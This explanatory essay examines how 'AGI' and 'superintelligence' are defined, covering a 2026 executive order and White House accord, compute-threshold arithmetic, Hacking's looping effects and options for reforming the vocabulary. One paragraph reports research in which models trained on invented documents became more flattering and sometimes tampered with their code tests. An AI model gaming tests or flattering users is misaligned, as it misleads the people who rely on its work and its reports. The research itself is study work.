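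In the order, "super intelligence" means exactly what federal law already calls artificial intelligence. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* gives the statutory definition, a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people set. A spam filter meets that definition, so it now counts as a superintelligence in a government report, although neither the filter nor its legal position has changed. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order alters no statute and puts no duties on private companies. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition, which only Congress could adopt. In late November, Trump wrote that the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory, according to *Trump Says Term 'Super Intelligence'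 Will Be Mandatory for Use in US* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

On the same day as the order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a single page, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, and asks companies for internal controls on their models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Neither the newspaper nor Arnold & Porter mentions a definition of superintelligence in the accord. The commitments apply to companies that train and deploy "frontier models", roughly the most advanced of the day, so the term "super intelligence" doesn't determine who is covered. American and Chinese officials also arranged talks that month without using the same term. Washington announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue"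 between the two countries, and Beijing called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

### Why a vague or chosen line can still be useful

People can disagree for generations about a word that does pick out something real. Lavoisier thought all acids contained oxygen. Humphry Davy showed that the acid we now call hydrochloric contains none, and chemists went on to propose several other definitions. Two of these are still in use and classify some substances differently. Acids were real throughout, and chemists could predict a good deal about them while the definition was in dispute. The disagreement over what "AGI" means doesn't tell us whether the term is like "acid" or like "phlogiston", which named nothing real, and nobody has shown that it is like "acid".

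The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to driving to the Bay Area. A driver leaving New York doesn't need to know whether the trip will end in Berkeley or San Jose, because the first few days of driving are much the same. Near the end, "the Bay Area" is too vague a destination, and two passengers who have agreed on it since New York may find that they want different exits.

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the same point by comparing "AGI" to a cloud, which has a definite position from far away but no edge from inside. The term was once a useful contrast to programs that could only filter spam or read postcodes. Today's systems satisfy some definitions and fall well short of others, so one person may use the word for o3 with tools, another for a machine that could run civilisation without people, and a third for a machine that works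 exactly like a human brain. She thinks "superintelligence" is still far enough off for the word to indicate a direction. According to a reply in *The term AGI is almost useless at this point*, it may not be so far off in some domains, which is quite possible because AI systems' abilities are uneven.

A line can also be worth drawing where there is no break in nature. Nobody's judgement improves overnight on their eighteenth birthday, but five-year-olds shouldn't be able to sign contracts, and judging every teenager separately would be slow and open to abuse. Eighteen is a convention that we can defend or attack with reasons. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 partly because it was sending eighteen-year-olds to war.

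The purpose can even fix the number. Suppose a safety review of a new model costs 1 unit, releasing a dangerous model without a review costs 50, and a review always catches the danger. If $p$ is the probability that the model is dangerous, reviewing it is worthwhile when

$$50p > 1, \quad \text{that is, when } p > 0.02$$

A regulator who set the line at a 2 per cent risk would have a good reason for it, even though no model changes in kind at that point. If the possible damage were 200 units, the right line would be 0.5 per cent.

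Risk is hard to measure, so legislators look for something they can count. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, describes a bill in Congress that would pause systems trained with more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and a smaller one has 70 billion, and Meta trained both on about 15 trillion tokens:

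$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{25}$$

$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

The line would fall between two models of the same design with much the same training data. Their similarity is a serious objection to inferring that the larger model has a different sort of mind, but not to the line itself, provided that larger models are on average riskier and developers can tell in advance which side a model will fall on. The line will also need to move as developers learn to get more from less computing.

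### Building machines to fit the word

Conventions for classifying people can change the people classified, which Ian Hacking called a looping effect. His best-known case is multiple personality, which American psychiatrists began to diagnose far more often in the 1970s. Patients learned from doctors, books and television what the condition was supposed to be like, and later patients reported many more personalities than earlier ones had. The classification had changed the patients, so psychiatrists had to revise it. Hacking thought that quarks, by contrast, are unaffected by what physicists call them.

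A chess program is unaffected by what people call it, but its developers care about the label and can rebuild the program to fit. Dog breeding works the same way. A kennel club publishes a standard, breeders select for it, and within some decades a population of dogs fits it. Bulldogs share a broad head and a flat face because those traits are in the standard, but they also share traits that aren't. In one British survey, more than four in five bulldog litters were born by caesarean, since the puppies' heads are large for their mothers' hips. Although "bulldog" began as a convention, a vet can now infer a lot about a dog from the label.

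Definitions of AGI may also be influencing what developers build. When a model scores zero for long-term memory on a well-known list of abilities, its developer has a reason to add that ability. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues worry that even the ARC benchmarks, which Chollet meant as a corrective, have become another score for developers to maximize. The definitions have also changed to fit the machines. Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If people remove from the definitions what machines can't do while developers add what the definitions require, machines will eventually count as AGI, partly by agreement.

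Language models may also show something closer to Hacking's looping effect, because they learn from text about AI. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic further trained models on invented documents, some describing Anthropic's Claude as often gaming its tests and others as never doing so. Models trained on the first set flattered users more and sometimes tried to tamper with the tests on their code, though standard training afterward removed the worst of this. So training a model on a description can help make the description true, at least for a trait like cheating, but describing a model as generally intelligent presumably won't teach it skills such as running a warehouse.

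Whether looping could make "AGI" a real kind depends on what the machines come to share besides the listed abilities. If developers use much the same methods to produce those abilities, their systems will also have unlisted properties in common, as bulldogs do. If each developer patches each gap in its own way, the systems will share little beyond the list. Even in the first case, the kind would include only machines, whereas the word "general" was meant to put people and machines in one class. Nobody bred humans to meet the list, so what we learned about the machines' unlisted properties wouldn't tell us much about people.

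### Reforming the vocabulary

| Option | Example | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the terms | Vallor on general intelligence | No short word for breadth, or for a machine beyond us |
| Replace them | "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" | The new word inherits the old disputes |
| Split them | Toner's separate milestones | Many terms, and no claim that they go together |
| Stipulate a meaning | A profit target or a computing limit | Exact, but possibly about the wrong thing |

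Dropping a word works only if people stop needing it. Toner notes that after ChatGPT appeared, people who might have retired "AGI" instead coined "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and treated it as something different. They evidently still needed a term to distinguish such systems from narrow ones.

Replacing a label can make things worse. The federal order took the only common word for a machine that surpasses everyone and applied it even to spam filters, so officials now need another word for such a machine. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation that fits all the definitions of AGI. Renaming the technology doesn't remove that difficulty.

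Law has to stipulate definitions, and for that purpose the useful part of *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* is its list of questions about authority. Aguilera Briones would ask who wrote a definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check, and who may revise it. A company that profits from declaring AGI might still have proposed a good test, but it shouldn't be the only judge of the result. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd adds a more basic requirement, that a definition should help identify an important concept. He thinks one demanding definition requires that we would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. That threshold is important whether or not it marks a difference in kind.

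Splitting the labels is most useful for research. Toner wants people who expect a great change to say which event they think will cause it, such as AI that does all AI research without help, AI that adapts as readily as people do, or AI that no longer needs people for its energy and chips. Claims about specific events like these are easier to prove wrong. Forecasters already have many terms for such events. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* defines one of them, "high-level machine intelligence", as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and predicts that it will come too late to be the event worth watching. Another, the "point of no return", is the day when people trying to reduce AI risks lose the ability to do so, though they may lose it gradually.

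Defining terms more exactly doesn't guarantee more exact thinking. Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but the same chance of full automation of labour only by 2116. A job consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job, and the 69-year gap is hard to explain. The respondents seem to have been reacting to the wording.

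Splitting the term into separate milestones would also test an assumption implicit in "AGI", that machines will satisfy all its definitions at about the same time. Toner recalls that this once seemed possible, and it might happen if progress ran smoothly from mouse to chimpanzee to human. If systems that reach one milestone soon reach the others, without developers working on each in turn, there is a case for putting the milestones back under a single name.
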